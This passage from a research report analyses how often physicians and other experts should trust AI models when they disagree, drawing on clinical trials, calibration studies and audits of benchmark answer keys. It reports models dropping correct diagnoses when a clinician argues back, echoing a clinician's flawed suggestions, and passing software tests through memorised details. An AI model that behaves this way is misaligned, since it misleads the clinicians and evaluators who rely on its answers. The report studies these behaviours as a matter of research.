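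When only CORA was right, physicians switched to its answer in 64.3% of decisions. Chanda and colleagues call this adoption rate for correct advice "relative AI reliance". When only the physician was right, physicians kept their own answer in 64.6% of decisions, which is the rate of resistance to wrong advice. Always ignoring CORA would have produced rates of 0% and 100%, and always following it would have produced 100% and 0%, so these physicians were using some judgment about when to switch.

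The physicians' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%, but it would have reached 87.5% had they always followed CORA (calculated here). They were right in 608 decisions and CORA in 644, a difference of 36. Cases where only one of them was initially right account for 30 of the 36, because physicians rejected 61 correct answers from CORA and kept only 31 correct answers of their own. In the other 6, a physician abandoned a correct answer that CORA shared, as also happened in the study of ear images.

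CORA was right in 61 of the 92 one-right cases where the physician didn't take its advice, or 66% (interval 56% to 75% if the decisions were independent, calculated here). Where physicians changed their answers in one-right cases, the change was for the better in 110 of 127, or 87%. The physicians' resistance therefore had some basis, since CORA was less reliable in the cases where they resisted, but it was still right about twice as often as they were in those cases.

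This is discounting as defined here, because the physicians gave CORA's answers less weight than its accuracy warranted. It may have been reasonable, since nobody had told them how accurate CORA was, and they never learned whether a recommendation had been correct. The loss in accuracy was also fairly modest. Resisting too often in one-right cases lowered the physicians' accuracy by about 4 points, while consulting CORA raised it by nearly 12.

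The table makes the same comparison for the trials described above. The last column shows how far assisted physicians closed the gap between unaided physicians and the model.

| Study and years of data | Model's lead over unaided physicians | Gain with the model | Share of the lead gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, 2023 | 16 points | 2 points | 13% |
| *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks*, 2023–24 | 7.3 points | 6.5 points | 89% |
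| Everett and colleagues, physician first, 2024–25 | 12 to 15 points | 6.8 points | 45% to 57% |
| Everett and colleagues, model first, 2024–25 | 12 to 15 points | 9.9 points | 66% to 83% |
| Chanda and colleagues, 2026 | 16.7 points | 11.8 points | 71% |

These shares are rough calculations made for this report. The first four rows compare rubric scores, and the uncertainty is large. In the 2023 trial, for example, the interval for the gain runs up to 8 points, which would be half of the model's lead. Still, if those physicians had discounted GPT-4 only as much as the dermatology group discounted CORA, they would have gained about 11 points, but they gained 2. Either they discounted it far more heavily, or many of them never saw a complete answer from GPT-4. Chen's observations make the second explanation quite likely, at least for some of them.

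All the physicians in the dermatology study used CORA, so the design can't separate CORA's effect from the effect of thinking again. Physicians and CORA were both wrong on 44 answers in the table, and none of those became right, which hints that thinking again did little. But a wrong suggestion from CORA could also have kept physicians from finding the right option.

The questions also favoured CORA. Chanda and colleagues used only questions for which CORA's search had found enough material, fewer than half of the original set. The questions came from public question banks that Llama 4 may have seen in training. On open-ended questions from newly published case reports, the Llama 4 version of CORA was right only 62.2% of the time. That format is harder, so this figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier one, but a physician who used CORA on unusual new cases would have had more reason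 to discount its answers.

Other studies have found similarly selective behaviour. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) reports that individual physicians corrected between 35.4% and 47.2% of their initially wrong diagnoses after AI assistance. These percentages count every wrong diagnosis, including those for which the AI had no correct answer. The equivalent figure for the dermatology study is 51% (110 of 215, calculated here), not far above that range. When physicians kept their diagnosis despite the AI's disagreement, they were more often right than wrong, though this varied between physicians.

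Nine primary care physicians in *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) also filtered the AI's suggestions. They added many of the tests and treatments it proposed, and their adherence to guidelines rose to 70.0%, with very few harmful changes. In one case, a physician rightly rejected its advice to start a thyroid hormone before a test confirmed the diagnosis. A high rejection rate doesn't always mean that physicians are discounting the AI's advice, because a system that lists every conceivable test will suggest many that a physician should reject.

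### Citations that seemed to support the answer

In the dermatology study, physicians' decisions depended heavily on whether they thought at least one cited passage supported CORA's answer. The last two rows of the table are this report's own calculations.

| | At least one citation seemed supportive | No citation seemed supportive |
|---|---|---|
| Physician adopted CORA's correct answer | 93 of 121 (77%) | 17 of 50 (34%) |
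| Physician kept her own correct answer | 8 of 23 (35%) | 23 of 25 (92%) |
| CORA's share of one-right cases | 84% | 67% |
| CORA's share of those in which the physician did not take its advice | 28 of 36 (78%) | 33 of 56 (59%) |

CORA was right in 84% of one-right cases when the physicians found support in its citations, compared with 67% when they found none, so it was sensible to give more weight to answers with supportive citations.

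But the physicians reacted far more strongly than this difference warranted. When a citation seemed to support the advice, they abandoned a correct answer in 15 of 23 decisions, almost as often as they abandoned a wrong one. When no citation seemed to support it, they rejected almost all the wrong advice, but also two thirds of the correct advice.

The physicians in this study therefore both discounted CORA and trusted it too much. Telling them to trust it more would have helped mainly where they saw no support and rejected 33 correct answers. It could have done more harm where a passage on the right disease or drug made a wrong answer look proven. Chanda and colleagues point out that a passage can be relevant to a question without containing the evidence needed to answer it.

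Only 48 decisions tested resistance to wrong advice, and only 23 of those had a citation that seemed supportive. The researchers also didn't vary the citations, so physicians who were already unsure of their answers may have been more likely both to find the cited passage convincing and to switch, in which case the citation did not cause the switch. Testing this would require showing different physicians the same answer with good, irrelevant or no citations.

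*Do I Trust the AI?* (2026) also provides evidence that physicians want reasons. Poorly supported reasoning lowered evaluators' trust in a model even when its diagnosis appeared correct. A physician who reacts this way will dismiss some correct answers, but the quality of the reasoning is one of the few clues she has about whether the model is wrong.

Explanations don't reliably prevent the opposite mistake of following bad advice. *AI Consilium* (2026) reports that clinicians in a study by Jabbour and colleagues made less accurate diagnoses when the AI's advice was systematically biased, even when it came with visual explanations. Chanda and colleagues also cite a trial in which flawed suggestions from a language model reduced the accuracy of even physicians trained in AI. Bad advice would do little harm if physicians mostly ignored advice that contradicted them.

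### How Kenyan clinicians responded to alerts

The studies so far tested physicians on written questions. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes how clinicians at Penda Health, a network of clinics in Nairobi, responded to a language model during real visits. The model runs in a tool, AI Consult, that checks clinicians' notes for possible errors. Penda's staff are mostly clinical officers, who have three years of academic training and a supervised year in practice.

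In the first version, from February 2024, clinicians had to click a button to get feedback, and did in about 60% of visits. Penda's quality team reviewed 100 of the responses and rated 85 good or outstanding. The reviewers also noted many cases in which clinicians hadn't acted on correct and practical feedback. This is another sign of discounting, this time in a clinic, but again there is no count of the cases.

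The second version ran automatically on GPT-4o. It showed a green, yellow or red signal at each stage of a visit. Clinicians had to acknowledge a red alert before continuing, but they could leave their decision unchanged. From 30 January to 18 April 2025, Penda randomly gave half of its clinicians access to the alerts. For the other half, the software generated the alerts but didn't display them, so the researchers could see how often clinicians resolved the problem without being alerted.

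At first, clinicians who saw the alerts left a red alert unresolved at the end of 35% to 40% of their visits, about the same as those who didn't see them. Penda then arranged for respected colleagues to coach the clinicians, discussed real examples with them, and showed each one how often they left alerts unresolved compared with their peers. The rate fell to 20% among clinicians who saw the alerts and stayed at 40% among those who didn't.

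Physicians who didn't know which clinicians had the tool rated a sample of the visits. In the first month, the tool did not clearly reduce errors of diagnosis or treatment. During the main study period, from 1 March, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (interval 7% to 18%). The tool seems to have helped once clinicians began to act on its alerts, as the discounting explanation predicts.

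However, part of the early problem came from the software and the timing of alerts, not from clinicians' judgment. The software was slow when many clinicians used it at once, which Penda fixed during the first month. Some clinicians also wrote their notes after the patient had gone to collect medicines, so the alert came too late. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that an unresolved red alert may mean that the clinician never saw it, didn't read it or deliberately overruled it. She could have been discounting the advice only in the last case.

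The ratings also give a rough idea of how often clinicians should have heeded the alerts. The physicians found a diagnostic error in 46.2% of visits that ended with a red alert about the diagnosis, and a treatment error in 68.1% of those that ended with a red alert about treatment. If the errors they found were the ones the alerts described, unresolved treatment alerts were probably right more often than not, and unresolved diagnosis alerts were right somewhat less than half the time. For tests, errors were about as common after a red alert (29.4%) as after a green signal (30.7%), so clinicians had little reason to heed those alerts.

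These figures include visits where the clinician never saw the alert, so they don't measure the quality of deliberate refusals. The raters agreed only modestly about what counted as an error (a kappa of about 0.23 for diagnosis and treatment). They judged the written notes, which a clinician could improve after an alert without changing the patient's care much. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, funded the study and took part in the analysis.

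A later randomised trial of patient outcomes, *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), enrolled 9,691 patients under the care of 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics between April and July 2025. One of the officers, Njeri, told Michigan Public (2026) that she would have sent a child home if AI Consult hadn't prompted her. She referred him to a specialist, who confirmed the diagnosis.

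*AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (NIHR Birmingham BRC, 2026) states that the tool was safe and improved the quality of decisions but did not significantly change short-term outcomes. ReachMD reports that treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients whose clinicians had the tool and 2.0% of those whose clinicians did not. Each group had only about 100 failures (calculated here), so the trial could have missed a worthwhile benefit even if clinicians had followed every good alert. According to epocrates, detecting a modest improvement in a similar setting would take more than 100,000 patients.

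## What distinguishes the disagreements that the model gets right?

The physicians in the dermatology study judged CORA's answers partly by whether the cited passages seemed to support them. A sign like this helps if a physician can see it before the correct answer is known, and if it appears more often when the model is right than when it is wrong. The two most useful signs are probably whether the physician has information that the model lacked, and whether the model answered before it was given her opinion. A second model's answer is informative mainly when it agrees with hers. Stated confidence and consistency over repeated runs seem to be weaker signs, and researchers have mostly measured them across all questions instead of within disagreements.

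### Information that only one side had

Reviewers at Cedars-Sinai noted why they preferred one recommendation to the other, and Zeltzer and colleagues list the reasons for the 111 disagreements in which at least one recommendation was inadequate or potentially harmful. The table gives the main reasons as percentages of those disagreements. For faults that either the AI or the physician could make, the last column shows how often the AI's recommendation was better (calculated here).

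| What the reviewers objected to | Physician at fault | AI at fault | AI better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing tests, or treatment without them | 22.8% | 3.3% | 87% |
| Missing in-person referral | 15.2% | 5.9% | 72% |
| Overlooked risk factor or warning sign | 4.4% | 3.1% | 59% |
| Departure from guidelines | 16.3% | | |
| Needless emergency referral | | 8.0% | |
| Patient's story changed or was inconsistent | | 6.2% | |
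| Wrong diagnosis, corrected by what the physician saw | | 4.4% | |

A physician doesn't have these verdicts when she reads the AI's advice, but she can see when it suggests a test or referral that she left out. When only the AI recommended seeing the patient in person, it was right about two times in three, if we compare the referrals that physicians wrongly omitted (15.2%) with the AI's needless emergency referrals (8.0%). The reviewers' list has no category for needless tests suggested by the AI, so its extra tests were probably right even more often. Such advice is also easy to check. For example, a physician who has treated a recurrent urinary infection without a urine culture can look up whether she should have ordered one.

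The AI had an advantage here because its developers had built guideline rules into it and the reviewers scored adherence to guidelines. Some rows also include very few cases, such as the one for overlooked risk factors, which has about eight.

In about 12 of the 40 cases in which reviewers preferred the physician, the physician had information that the AI lacked. Some patients gave different answers in the intake chat and on the video call, for example about whether they were short of breath. In other cases the physician could see the problem, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye or thrush in the mouth. A physician can recognise this kind of disagreement just by checking whether the AI received the fact behind her diagnosis. With a language model, she can often add the missing fact and ask again.

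But adding an image may not be enough. Sharma, Sharma and Baalwan (2026), in *ClinEdge*, gave seven current systems, including ChatGPT 5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, 32 real cases, nearly all with an X-ray or other scan. Graders passed 21% of the answers, and the best systems passed 8 of the 32 cases. The systems tended to stop at the first abnormality in an image and to rely on a misleading history even when the scan contradicted it.

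These pass rates don't measure how well models do in ordinary practice, because clinicians picked cases with a feature they expected to make the models fail. One surgeon led both the selection and the grading, though a panel of 19 physicians reviewed his work. The benchmark also has ties to a company. Still, a specialist would notice the features the clinicians picked, such as a second fracture behind an obvious one or an implant that rules out the usual operation. A specialist whose answer rests on a feature like that has good reason to keep it when a model disagrees.

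### Cases on which physicians disagree with each other

An early result seems to show that models are reliable on straightforward cases and unreliable on hard ones. *Language Models and a Second Opinion Use Case* (Noever, 2024) tested models on 183 difficult cases from Medscape, a website for clinicians where readers vote on the answer. The strongest models of the time, such as GPT-4o, matched the physicians' most popular answer on over 81% of straightforward questions but only 43% of complex ones. On the 25 questions that divided physicians most, they matched it 44% of the time.

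But the most popular answer is a poor reference standard for those 25 questions. Noever selected them because the leading answer had less than 1.2 times as many votes as the runner-up. A typical voter would therefore have matched the "correct" answer on at most 55% of them (calculated here), or about three more questions than the models, which matched it on 44%. When a model chose the runner-up, it was marked wrong for an answer that nearly as many physicians had given. A few more votes could have reversed the answer key, and a specialist's vote counted no more than anyone else's.

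Newer work has the same problem. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) analyses 186 physicians' judgments of whether a model's response met particular criteria. The physicians disagreed in 22.5% of cases, and agreement between them ranged from 55% to 75%. Even a hospital's recorded diagnosis can be disputed. In *On-premise medical AI agents for reliable clinical decision-making* (September 2026), blinded physicians reviewed 181 cases and in 4.4% of them judged the AI's diagnosis valid although it conflicted with the record.

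In the Polish study, which had designated diagnoses, the physicians' accuracy fell on complex cases, while Doctorina's hardly changed. Difficulty alone therefore doesn't reliably indicate whether the model or the physician is right, because a case may be hard for the physician, the model or both. A vote among divided physicians can't determine which of these is true.

### Whether the model had seen the physician's opinion

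*Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (Lopez, Everett and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a clinician's view changes a model's answer. The researchers used 61 cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and eight models in 21 configurations, with 20 runs per case. Each model received the case either alone or with a clinician's list of possible diagnoses and next steps. One version of the list included the correct diagnosis, while the other omitted it and substituted next steps that an inexperienced clinician might propose. The researchers instructed the models to analyse the case independently and not to mimic the clinician.

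With the good list, the models included the correct diagnosis 20.4 percentage points more often than when they worked alone. Part of this gain must be copying, since the correct diagnosis was on the list. With the flawed list, they included it 5.4 points less often on average than when they worked alone. The loss was 29.8 points for GPT-4o and close to zero for Gemini 3 Pro. GPT-5 with its reasoning mode off included the correct diagnosis 75.5% of the time alone and 65.1% of the time with the flawed list. A physician who shared a wrong diagnosis with that model would therefore have lost about one in seven of the corrections it could have offered (calculated here).

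The researchers also used lists of diagnoses that real physicians had written in the trial by Everett and colleagues. GPT-4o's list shared at least three diagnoses with the physician's list in 8.3% of runs before the model saw the physician's list, and in 79.4% afterwards.

It therefore matters whether the model answers before or after seeing the physician's diagnosis. If it sees only the case and reaches the same diagnosis, it has done so independently. If it has already seen her diagnosis, it may have copied it, and she can't tell from the text. Copying also removes some disagreements, including ones in which the model would have been right. This changes the set of disagreements that remain, so an accuracy measured on independent answers no longer applies to them.

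If a model still disagrees after the physician objects, its disagreement can still be informative, but how informative depends on the model. In a second experiment, each model chose a final diagnosis and a simulated clinician then argued against it. The clinician argued for the correct diagnosis if the model was wrong, and for a plausible wrong one if the model was right. The first two columns of figures come from Lopez and colleagues. The last two are calculated here and assume that the model and the physician were equally likely to be right before the argument.

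| Model | Gave up a correct diagnosis | Gave up a wrong diagnosis for the correct one | Chance the model was right if it holds firm | Chance the model was right if it gives way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 97.0% | 100.0% | Almost never holds firm | 49% |
| Qwen3-80B-A3B-Instruct | 74.6% | 93.5% | 80% | 44% |
| GPT-5, reasoning off | 45.7% | 86.4% | 80% | 35% |
| GPT-5, most reasoning | 6.2% | 26.3% | 56% | 19% |

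GPT-4o conceded to nearly everyone, so a physician who persuaded it learned almost nothing about who was right. GPT-5 with the most reasoning rarely conceded, so its persistence was little evidence that it was right, but when it did concede, its first answer had usually been wrong. These percentages are approximate, because the cases a model gets right tend to be easier than the ones it gets wrong, and the simulated arguments were shorter and tidier than real ones.

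Phrasing also mattered. GPT-5 with reasoning off gave up a correct diagnosis in 45.7% of runs when the clinician gave reasons and in 16.5% when she only asserted her view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed the opposite pattern, at 42.9% with reasons and 73.9% without. Lopez and colleagues recommend getting the model's own list first if it is easily swayed. When they instead added a statement such as "I am not confident in my reasoning" to the clinician's input, the three models tested recovered most or all of the diagnoses lost because of the flawed list.

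### What a second model adds

A physician who disagrees with one model might ask another. The Polish study by Nkansah and colleagues gives a rough estimate of how much this would help. Doctorina missed the designated diagnosis in 27 of the 150 cases, and at least one of the four other models got it right in 19 of those. Asking just one more model would probably help less often, because the count of 19 assumes that the physician asks all four and knows which one to believe. In 3 of the 19 cases, only one of the four was right.

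A single second opinion does less well. The counts below are calculated from the published figures, and the first row shows Doctorina rerun on the same cases. The last two columns are based on the assumption that Doctorina and a physician disagree, that one of them is right and each is equally likely to be, and that the second opinion agrees with one of them.

| Second opinion | Right when Doctorina was right | Right when Doctorina was wrong | Chance Doctorina is right if the second opinion backs it | Chance Doctorina is right if the second opinion backs the physician |
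|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctorina, run again | 111 of 123 | 10 of 27 | 59% | 21% |
| Kimi K3 | 106 of 123 | 12 of 27 | 61% | 24% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 of 123 | 11 of 27 | 58% | 31% |

Kimi K3 corrected 12 of Doctorina's misses. Running Doctorina again corrected 10, some of them technical failures, so on these cases a different company's model was hardly more useful than a second try. When Kimi agreed with Doctorina, the chance that Doctorina was right rose from 50% to only 61%, because the two models shared so many errors. It would have risen to 79% if their errors had been independent. When Kimi agreed with the physician, the chance that Doctorina was right fell to 24%, close to the 21% expected with independent errors. A second model that repeats the first model's answer should therefore shift a physician's judgment only a little, but one that independently reaches her own answer should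 reassure her a good deal.

These figures assume that, both when Doctorina is right and when it is wrong, the second model is equally accurate whether or not the physician is right. That can't be quite true, since some cases are hard for everyone. All five systems missed the diagnosis in 8 cases, but we would expect fewer than one such case if their errors were independent. In 7 of the 8, every physician who saw the case also missed the diagnosis.

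A physician would therefore rarely have been right when all five systems were wrong. All five were right in 70 cases. If physicians missed a quarter of those (a hypothetical figure), the systems would all have been right and the physician wrong about 17 times, while the reverse would have happened at most once. But the 7 cases that everyone missed may reflect problems with the designated diagnoses as much as failures by the systems. Nkansah and colleagues mention ambiguous references as a possible cause.

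The imaging cases give a reason not to rely on unanimity among models elsewhere. All seven systems failed 11 of the 32 cases, although the patients' outcomes had shown which management was correct. On 9 of the 11 multiple-choice cases, a majority chose the same wrong option. Sharma and colleagues conclude that a second opinion from a different vendor is rarely an independent check.

Models trained on similar text seem to learn similar mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models were both wrong on one large set of benchmarks, they gave the same answer 60% of the time, and that errors were more strongly correlated among more accurate models. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on each of 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote of the 15 scored only 84.3%, and the best single model scored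 90.5%.

Giving models the same sources can make their answers overlap more. In *Agentic retrieval-augmented reasoning reshapes collective reliability under model variability*, Farajiamiri, Sopa and colleagues (2026) put 169 radiology questions to 34 models, first without help and then with an evidence report on each question that was identical for all models. With the report, more models agreed on the correct answer for 95 questions and on a wrong answer for 11. The report helped more often than it hurt, but on those 11 questions a physician who answered correctly would have seen more models contradict her.

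The same paper reports a correlation of 0.88 between the strength of the majority and the share of models that were right. This correlation is partly automatic, because the two quantities are identical whenever the majority is right. In *Fusion-Augmented Large Language Models* (2025), diagnoses that GPT-4 and Claude 3 agreed on were right 91.3% of the time on one dataset and 77.6% on another, but those figures include easy cases, on which a physician would have agreed too.

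Comparing models' reasons may not show whether their agreement reflects shared knowledge or shared error. *Right Answer, Wrong Reason* (2026) found that pairs of models gave the same clinical answer 81% of the time but had only about 9% of their cited clinical concepts in common. The models may have reached the same answer independently in different ways, or their stated reasons may have had little to do with how they reached it. The paper favours the second interpretation. Having one AI agent criticise another's diagnosis did not improve accuracy in the on-premise study, where it was 87.1% with a critic and 88.4% without one.

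### Stated confidence

A physician can also ask the model how sure it is, which would be very useful if the answer were reliable for each case. Suppose the physician is right 75% of the time, the model's stated confidence is exactly its chance of being right, and their errors are otherwise independent. The earlier formula, with stated confidence in place of overall accuracy, then gives how often the model is right when exactly one of them is right. At 95% confidence, the model would be right in 86% of these cases. At 70%, it would be right in only 44%, so she would do better to keep her own answer. Even if the model's confidence is accurate over all cases, it is therefore too high when she and the model disagree.

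Real confidence scores are less informative. In *Calibration of Self-Reported Confidence and Accuracy of Large Language Models*, Boie, Reis and colleagues (2026) asked six models 2,000 medical exam questions each and had them rate their certainty from 0 to 100 after answering. They grouped the answers by stated confidence and compared each group's average confidence with the share that was right. The average gap was 6.0 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 6.3 for GPT-5 and 12.7 for GPT-4o. The gap was about three times as large in social and preventive medicine, the worst specialty, as in dermatology, the best.

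The gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy can be small even when its confidence doesn't separate right answers from wrong ones. GPT-5 was right on 91.1% of the questions. If it had claimed 91% confidence every time, the gap would have been almost zero, but nobody could have used its confidence to decide which answers to doubt.

Some models give most of their answers the same certainty rating. In *Patient-Facing Radiology Communication with LLMs*, a 2026 study of questions about radiology reports, GPT-4o mini rated its certainty 9 out of 10 for 84.0% of its answers, and Grok rated its certainty 10 out of 10 for 69.2%. The correlation between certainty and accuracy was at most 0.124. *The Patient Is Always Right?* (2026) found that models rated their confidence in almost every leading diagnosis 4 or 5 out of 5, then often dropped even the ones rated 5 when a simulated patient objected.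 MedGemma-27B did so in 26.7% of conversations and Llama-3.1-8B in 93.5%.

*Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions*, a 2025 study of older models, found that for every model tested, the probability the model assigned to the words of its answer predicted correctness more accurately than its stated confidence did. Ordinary chat windows don't display these probabilities.

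None of these studies compared confidence with correctness in cases where a physician disagreed. The Cedars-Sinai visits where the AI withheld its advice could have provided a similar test, but the reviewers didn't score them, so nobody knows whether that advice would have been worse.

### Asking the same model again

An answer that changes from run to run is a reason for doubt, since at most one version can be right, but a consistent answer can also be wrong. In *Unanimously Wrong*, Wang, Wang and Yang (2026) sampled eight answers to each question from small open models. On exam-style questions from the MedQA benchmark, all eight answers matched in 746 cases and were wrong in 100 of them (13.4%). On expert-level questions, 79.0% of the unanimous answers were wrong. A model that has learned something false can repeat it every time. Larger models would make fewer errors, but the mechanism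 should be the same.

Other evidence on consistency is mixed. *Artificial Intelligence for Biomedical Diagnostics*, a 2026 study of how models read electrocardiograms, found that the most accurate model was the least consistent and the most consistent was the least accurate. *A statistical framework for evaluating the repeatability and reproducibility* found that GPT-4's right and wrong diagnoses were equally repeatable under four of five prompts. In *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026), models mostly made the same recommendation each time they were given a clinical decision, even when a panel of physicians was split on it.

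Running a model repeatedly was more useful for filtering out advice it had copied from a clinician. Lopez and colleagues kept only the next steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs. With this filter, models echoed 5.3% of potentially fatal suggestions, down from 32.1%, and 73.1% of the helpful steps remained. A few models, including GPT-4o, still echoed many of the dangerous suggestions.

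Changing the question may reveal more than repeating it. When Sharma and colleagues presented the same patient and image as a multiple-choice question and as an open one, 16 of 42 verdicts changed between pass and fail. Wang and colleagues showed the model evidence against its unanimous answer. Wrong answers changed 14.0% to 26.5% of the time and correct ones 3.3% to 5.5%, depending on the model and the questions. If those rates hold for the MedQA questions, a change raises the chance that the original answer was wrong from 13% to between 28% and 55% (calculated here). Most wrong answers did not change, however, so a physician who sees no change has learned very little.

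## How often is the model right against experts outside medicine?

Outside medicine, the share of disagreements in which the model is right ranges from under 20% to over 80%, mainly because the tasks differ so much. When GPT-5 flagged mistakes in published AI papers, human checkers confirmed 83% of them. When GPT-5.2 contradicted the answer key of a very hard academic exam, it was right in roughly 15% to 21% of cases. When models and neuroscientists predicted the results of the same experiments, the model was probably right in about 72% of their disagreements, close to the 71% found earlier for management research pitches. The exam and neuroscience figures are estimates calculated here from published totals.

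### Answer keys that turned out to be wrong

Researchers compare models on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with answers usually written by experts. When a model's answer differs from the answer key, the model's answer counts as wrong. Several audits in 2025 and 2026 found that the expert was often wrong.

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 doctoral-level questions. *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam* (Ríos, 2025) reports that the research organisation FutureHouse checked the exam's 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions, using independent experts and an AI agent that searches the scientific literature. Published research contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%. The other 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* reports that the experts who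 originally reviewed the questions spent only a few minutes on each and did not have to check the answers fully. Scale AI, which helped create the exam, later ran its own check and put the error rate at 18%.

The exam's makers designed it so that the leading models of the time would fail. Choosing questions this way tends to raise the share with wrong answer keys. Suppose experts draft 1,000 questions, the key is wrong for 50 of them, and a model knows the true answer to 80%, whether or not the key is right. The model fails 190 of the 950 sound questions. It also seems to fail all 50 faulty ones, because its right answers don't match the key and its wrong answers probably don't either. If the makers keep only the 240 questions the model failed, the share with a wrong key rises from 5% to 21%.

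In this invented example, the model contradicts the answer key on all 240 questions and is right on 40 of them, or 17%. On another 10, both the key and the model are wrong. To measure how often the model was right, auditors therefore have to compare its answers with the corrected ones as well as count the errors in the key.

Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) checked the whole exam in *HLE-Verified*. Their experts confirmed 668 questions, corrected 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. One faulty question was about a technique in which one model drafts text and another accepts or rejects it. Test-takers had to say how often the second model would accept the draft if the two models were identical. The official answer was less than 100%, because of small numerical differences in how the hardware runs the two steps, but in theory the answer is exactly 100%.

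The researchers then gave models both versions of the text-only questions whose wording or answer they had corrected. The first two columns of figures show their results. The last column was calculated for this report and covers only these questions.

| Model | Accuracy on original version | Accuracy on corrected version | Accuracy when it contradicted the original key |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 14% | 52% | 44% to 61% |
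| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% | 50% | 38% to 63% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% | 49% | 37% to 60% |
| Qwen3-Max-Thinking | 14% | 48% | 40% to 57% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% | 48% | 40% to 56% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 8% | 47% | 43% to 52% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% | 43% | 38% to 47% |

The last column assumes that a model gave the same answer to both versions of a question. The lower figure applies if all the answers that matched the original key were still right after the correction, and the higher figure applies if none of them were. So even on questions where experts had found a fault, a model that contradicted the key was right only about half the time.

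The researchers selected these questions because the experts had made mistakes, as in the collections of known misdiagnoses discussed earlier. Over the whole exam, models were right in a much smaller share of disagreements. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose by 38 points on the corrected questions and by 10 points on the full text-only exam, so the corrected questions must make up about 26% of that exam. GPT-5.2 contradicted the original key on 67% of all questions. If the official answers that the researchers left unchanged are correct, it was right in 15% to 21% of these disagreements (calculated here). The same calculation gives 11% to 21% for the other six models.

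Some of the 689 unsettled questions may also have wrong keys, which could raise these figures. But the experts who corrected the questions could consult solutions from several models. They made the final decisions themselves, but if a model's wrong solution persuaded them, the corrected key would favour models. Zhai and colleagues work at Alibaba, which makes the Qwen models, though Qwen3-Max-Thinking did no better than its competitors on the corrected questions.

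The models' stated confidence also seemed to reflect some of the faults. On questions with faulty wording, it rose by about 2 to 11 points on average after the correction. Unusually low confidence could therefore be a reason to reread the question, although a shift of a few points would be hard to spot in a single case.

### Software tests and mathematics problems

SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of 500 real software bugs. A model receives the code and a description of the bug, and writes a fix. The fix counts as right if it passes automated tests from the project's own repair, which serve as the expert standard here. When OpenAI created the benchmark in 2024, three experienced engineers independently checked each problem and its tests, and OpenAI removed the problems they found faulty.

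OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) describes a second check, covering 138 problems that o3, a 2025 model, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and another team rechecked any fault they reported. They found serious faults in 82 of the problems (59.4%). In 49, the tests required details that a correct fix didn't need. In 26, the tests checked for features that the description didn't mention, and the other 7 had miscellaneous faults (counts calculated here from the percentages).

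One test imports a function called `get_annotation`, a name the bug description doesn't mention, so a working fix that uses a different name fails. In another case, the tests cover three bugs but the description covers only one. OpenAI reports that models often fixed the described bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

In such cases the model was right and the test was wrong, but OpenAI did not publish a count of them. The 59.4% is the share of problems with faulty tests among those o3 had trouble with, and o3 could also have written bad fixes for some of these problems. The 82 faulty problems are 16% of the full benchmark, and the true share is higher if any of the other 362 problems are faulty too. OpenAI also has an interest in the result, since faulty tests make its models' failures look less serious.

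The audit also found that a model can pass a test for the wrong reason. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI had judged almost impossible to solve from the description. In one, the model's written reasoning mentioned a parameter it had apparently memorized from the software's release notes. All the models OpenAI tested could reproduce details of some problems or their solutions. Agreement between a model and a published answer is therefore weaker evidence than it appears.

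FrontierMath is a set of unpublished mathematics problems that expert mathematicians wrote and vetted. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* announced that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems, and that most of these flags were probably valid. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* put the share of problems with errors at 42% after a human review. Of the original 350 problems, Epoch AI corrected 135 and removed 12.

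The 42% is a share of the whole set, so it doesn't have the selection problem of the SWE-bench audit. It suggests that even careful experts often make mistakes in problems that take hours or days to solve. But we can't tell from these counts how many of the AI's flags the reviewers confirmed, because the May figure covers only fatal errors and the June figure covers all errors, including any that the AI missed. The counts also don't show how often a model had already given the corrected answer.

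### Mistakes that models report in published papers

A model can also disagree with an expert by claiming that her paper contains an error. If the claim is specific enough to be true or false, such as that an equation is missing a minus sign, exactly one of them is right. The model's accuracy in these disagreements is then the share of its claims that turn out to be true.

In *To Err Is Human*, Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues (2025) measured how often GPT-5 was right when it claimed to have found a mistake in a published paper. They gave it papers from two leading AI conferences and a journal and told it to look only for objective mistakes, such as wrong formulas, miscalculations and contradictions between text and tables. A second run of GPT-5 then reviewed each claim and removed the ones it considered false. For 60 of the papers, the researchers checked all 316 remaining claims and confirmed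 263, or 83.2%. If the claims were independent, the 95% interval would be 79% to 87% (calculated here), but it should be somewhat wider because each paper contributed about five claims.

Some of the confirmed mistakes were serious. One paper used a mathematical step that isn't valid for the kind of policy it analysed, which undermined three of its four main theoretical results. Another claimed to prove that a method always gives different graphs different representations, but the researchers constructed two different graphs that it represents identically. A third gave the size of a dataset as 30 million pairs when it was about 0.3 million. But most of the mistakes were minor, such as a table that lists 1,000 steps where the text gives 500.

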